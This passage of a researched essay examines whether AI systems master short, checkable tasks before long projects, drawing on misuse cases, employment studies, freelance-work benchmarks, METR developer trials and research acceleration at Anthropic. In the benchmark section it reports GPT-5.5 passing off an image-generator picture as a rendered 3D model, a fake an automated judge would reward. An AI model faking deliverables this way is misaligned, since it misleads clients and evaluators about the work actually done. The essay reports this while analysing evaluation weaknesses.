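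Each failure gives defenders another chance to notice an attacker. Anthropic eventually detected the spying campaign because the activity went on for so long. Attackers can tolerate that risk if they only need one good result quickly, but much less easily if they need to remain inside a system for months.

### When people supply the long plan

The order is also a poor guide to misuse if it is based only on what an AI can do alone. Barak and Edelman expected people assisted by short-term AI systems to compete well with long-term AI planners, and criminals and spies can use such systems too. In the 2025 campaign, people supplied a long-term purpose and a list of targets, and Claude did hours of work at a time. A misused model can therefore contribute to a harm long before it could cause the same harm alone.

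Biological weapons are the hardest harm to place in the order. Laboratory work is slow and mistakes are expensive, so project length and feedback would put them near the end. But a person with months to spend could run the project and ask a model for help along the way, so the harm could come before models can run such projects themselves.

AI companies treated the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons as urgent well before agents could run long projects. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. Anthropic's filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them, but ai.rud.is reports that one had a gap for eleven months, and that Anthropic raised its earlier rating of chemical and biological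 risk after finding it.

Neither account describes an actual attack. If one happened, it could cause very great harm without a series of smaller harms before it. That would be evidence against Christiano's order, even though no AI had made a long plan. How likely this is depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge that a model can supply rather than in laboratory skill that it can't.

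## 2023 to 2026: which effects on jobs and AI research came first

If AI systems learn tasks that are quick to check before they learn long projects, their effects on work should come in a similar order. AI would probably take over separate tasks before whole jobs, and work that is quick to check before work that needs judgement. It would probably affect junior staff before the people responsible for projects.

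That tasks come before jobs is almost true by definition, because a job consists of tasks. The useful question is how much the leftover tasks hold a worker back. If AI takes over a share a of the working time and does that share s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. An AI that does 80% of a job ten times as fast makes the worker 3.6 times as fast overall. If it did that 80% instantly, the worker would be only five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before.

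The table compares an imaginary junior programmer with an imaginary project lead, who spends most of the week on clients, priorities and other people's work.

| | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up if AI codes ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI codes instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior programmer | 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| Project lead | 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Better coding tools soon stop making much difference to the project lead. But the formula doesn't give the number of jobs. A firm whose programmers work 3.6 times as fast might employ fewer of them, or it might lower its prices and sell so much more software that it hires more.

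### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on junior staff comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could do their tasks, then compared employment in the more and less exposed ones.

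They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

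By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study were 13% and 16%, but those were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to have AI do a task outright, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. That is very close to the predicted order, but it is a conjecture, because payroll records don't measure how quickly anyone can check the work.

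The same figures are also consistent with feedback mattering little. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, and models may do this work well because their training data covers it so thoroughly. Firms that need slightly less labour also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job most, whichever tasks AI has taken over.

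Economists also dispute whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began the year ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

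The researchers acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The study is good evidence that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but considerably weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI wouldn't reliably show its effect on jobs. The count would miss cases where AI led a firm to hire fewer graduates, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

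### Single documents and whole freelance projects

Employment depends on prices, management and the state of the economy as well as on what AI can do. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, measures AI's ability more directly than employment figures do. It tests whether AI can produce single pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and experts compare the AI's version with a professional's.

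The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and the average price was $633. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

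| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI delivers | One work product | A complete freelance project |
| Best early score, 2025 | Nearly 50% as good as or better than a professional's | 2.5% |
| Later score against professionals, 2026 | 83% | 15.8% |

OpenAI reported the 83% result for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the 15.8% result for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

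Some newer GDPval results compare models with one another instead of with professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* with 1,866 points, nine more than the runner-up. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. OpenAI has also built a second version of GDPval with longer assignments, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor did, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

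The difference between 83% and 15.8% is what one would expect if AI systems mastered pieces of work before whole projects, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, animation or audio, which require an agent to operate graphical software and judge how the result looks or sounds.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancers and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that combining steps is the main obstacle. Models failed at some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The best model succeeded on fewer than 40 projects, so these rates are rough estimates, but they differ clearly from the steady decline METR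 found on software tasks.

How easily work can be checked may explain more than how long it takes. The benchmark has an automated judge, a frontier agent that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. Its threshold was set so that it agreed with people on the average success rate of older models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model. The 3D model was malformed, but a judge would have to open it to notice. A developer who used this judge's scores for reinforcement learning would reward that kind of fake.

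The best result rose sixfold in less than a year, even without a reliable automatic score. Some of the gain came from the harness, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a second agent to criticise their drafts, and a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30 in the original tests.

Neither benchmark covers a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. The Remote Labor Index also excludes the projects that would best test the effect of slow feedback, which are those that require contact with the client or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking.

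The order of these effects is probably a matter of degree. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Performance improved gradually across the range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of them. AI is therefore unlikely to finish changing one category of office work before it begins to change the next.

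### Programmers with and without AI

AI tools slowed developers down in METR's first randomised trial, although coding tools should speed up AI research early because it involves a lot of programming. In early 2025, 16 developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

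In METR's study, developers who already knew their code extremely well took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete hour-long tasks in METR's test suite about half the time, but that ability evidently wasn't enough to help these developers.

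METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published results that suggested a speed-up. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

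METR doesn't trust these figures either, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

If developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial can miss nearly all of the benefit. For example, a developer might have five tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and five that AI cuts from 20 hours each to two. AI reduces the total from 125 hours to 35, but if the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial would show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task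 took. METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably too low but can't tell by how much.

Surveys avoid this problem but are subject to the one from 2025, that people misjudge their own speed. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The two groups were different, but this is still a reason to discount the survey figures heavily.

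### The pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Under the bottleneck formula, even instant coding could at most double the speed of research if coding was half of a researcher's job.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the true gain was more than double. The formula assumes that every piece of research needs the same proportions of coding and other work. If that were so, the amount of code could not have grown more than twofold either, because researchers would have run out of time for the rest. Since it grew eightfold, they must have changed how they work, perhaps by running an experiment where they would once have argued about whether it was worthwhile. Under a standard economic model that allows such substitution,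 the calculation published by METR (2026) gives

8^0.5 = 2.8.

This depends on each line of code being as useful as before. One reader objected that his team now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

METR's November assessment judged the pace of Anthropic's research by the models it produced, which is a better measure than the amount of code. METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff over about 11 weeks. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

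Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain with the strongest internal model, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company, because in the bottleneck formula, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the same speed doubles the overall speed. The rest could include waiting for training runs and deciding what to try. But the polls were informal, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

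ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Members of METR's team also disagreed with each other.

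The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so Anthropic could have doubled its pace at producing the abilities predicted to come early while gaining much less in research judgement.

### A shorter interval between short tasks and long projects

Faster research could bring the later abilities sooner without changing their order. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If getting from week-long to year-long projects takes two years of research at the old pace, it would take one year at double the pace.

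That is the most favourable case. If half of those two years is spent waiting for long practice runs to end or for customers to react, faster research shortens only the other half, and the interval falls to 18 months. AI researchers might also find a way to learn long projects from far fewer attempts, which would reduce the waiting, but nobody has shown that they can.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting AI's acceleration of research twice. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI gave researchers while they were developing the models METR measured. Only a further increase in that help would be a reason to expect a shorter doubling time.

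A shorter interval between AI doing short tasks and running long projects would matter because companies, schools and courts adapt on their own schedule. If a company needs three years to reorganise around AI that does short tasks, and AI can run long projects after one year, the company may have to adapt to both changes at once. People would then get little warning from employment figures, even though AI systems had gained the abilities in the expected order.

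### Cost, regulation, trust and slow adoption

Effects on jobs could also arrive in this order for reasons unrelated to how models learn, such as cost. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every freelance project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not counting the cost of paying someone to pick out the acceptable ones. The average project originally cost $633. But at a 50% success rate, each acceptable result would cost $300, so cost is an obstacle here mainly because the agents are unreliable.

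Regulation can keep responsibility with people however capable the AI is. In medicine, for example, a doctor has to sign a prescription. But software has few such rules, so regulation can't explain why AI wrote code well before it could run software projects.

Trust is harder to separate from the claim about learning. An employer can give AI an easily checked task without trusting it, and would do so first even if models were equally good at everything. Tasks that are quick to check therefore have an advantage both in training and at work. The Remote Labor Index helps separate the two effects because its evaluators judged only finished work. They still rejected 84% of the best model's projects, so employers' caution can't be the whole explanation.

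Slow adoption may help explain why total employment has changed so little. Individuals have taken up AI quickly, with generative AI reaching about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But businesses were still rapidly expanding their use in 2026. OpenAI found, according to Newsroom America, that requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, with technical departments in the lead. Those departments also have a lot of work that a program can check, so their lead fits either explanation.

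AI companies come closest to removing these obstacles. Their staff can use the strongest models before anyone else, have a strong incentive to automate their own work, and don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent write code. Even so, people at Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and OpenAI's agents did far less planning than coding. Lack of access or enthusiasm can't easily explain these findings.
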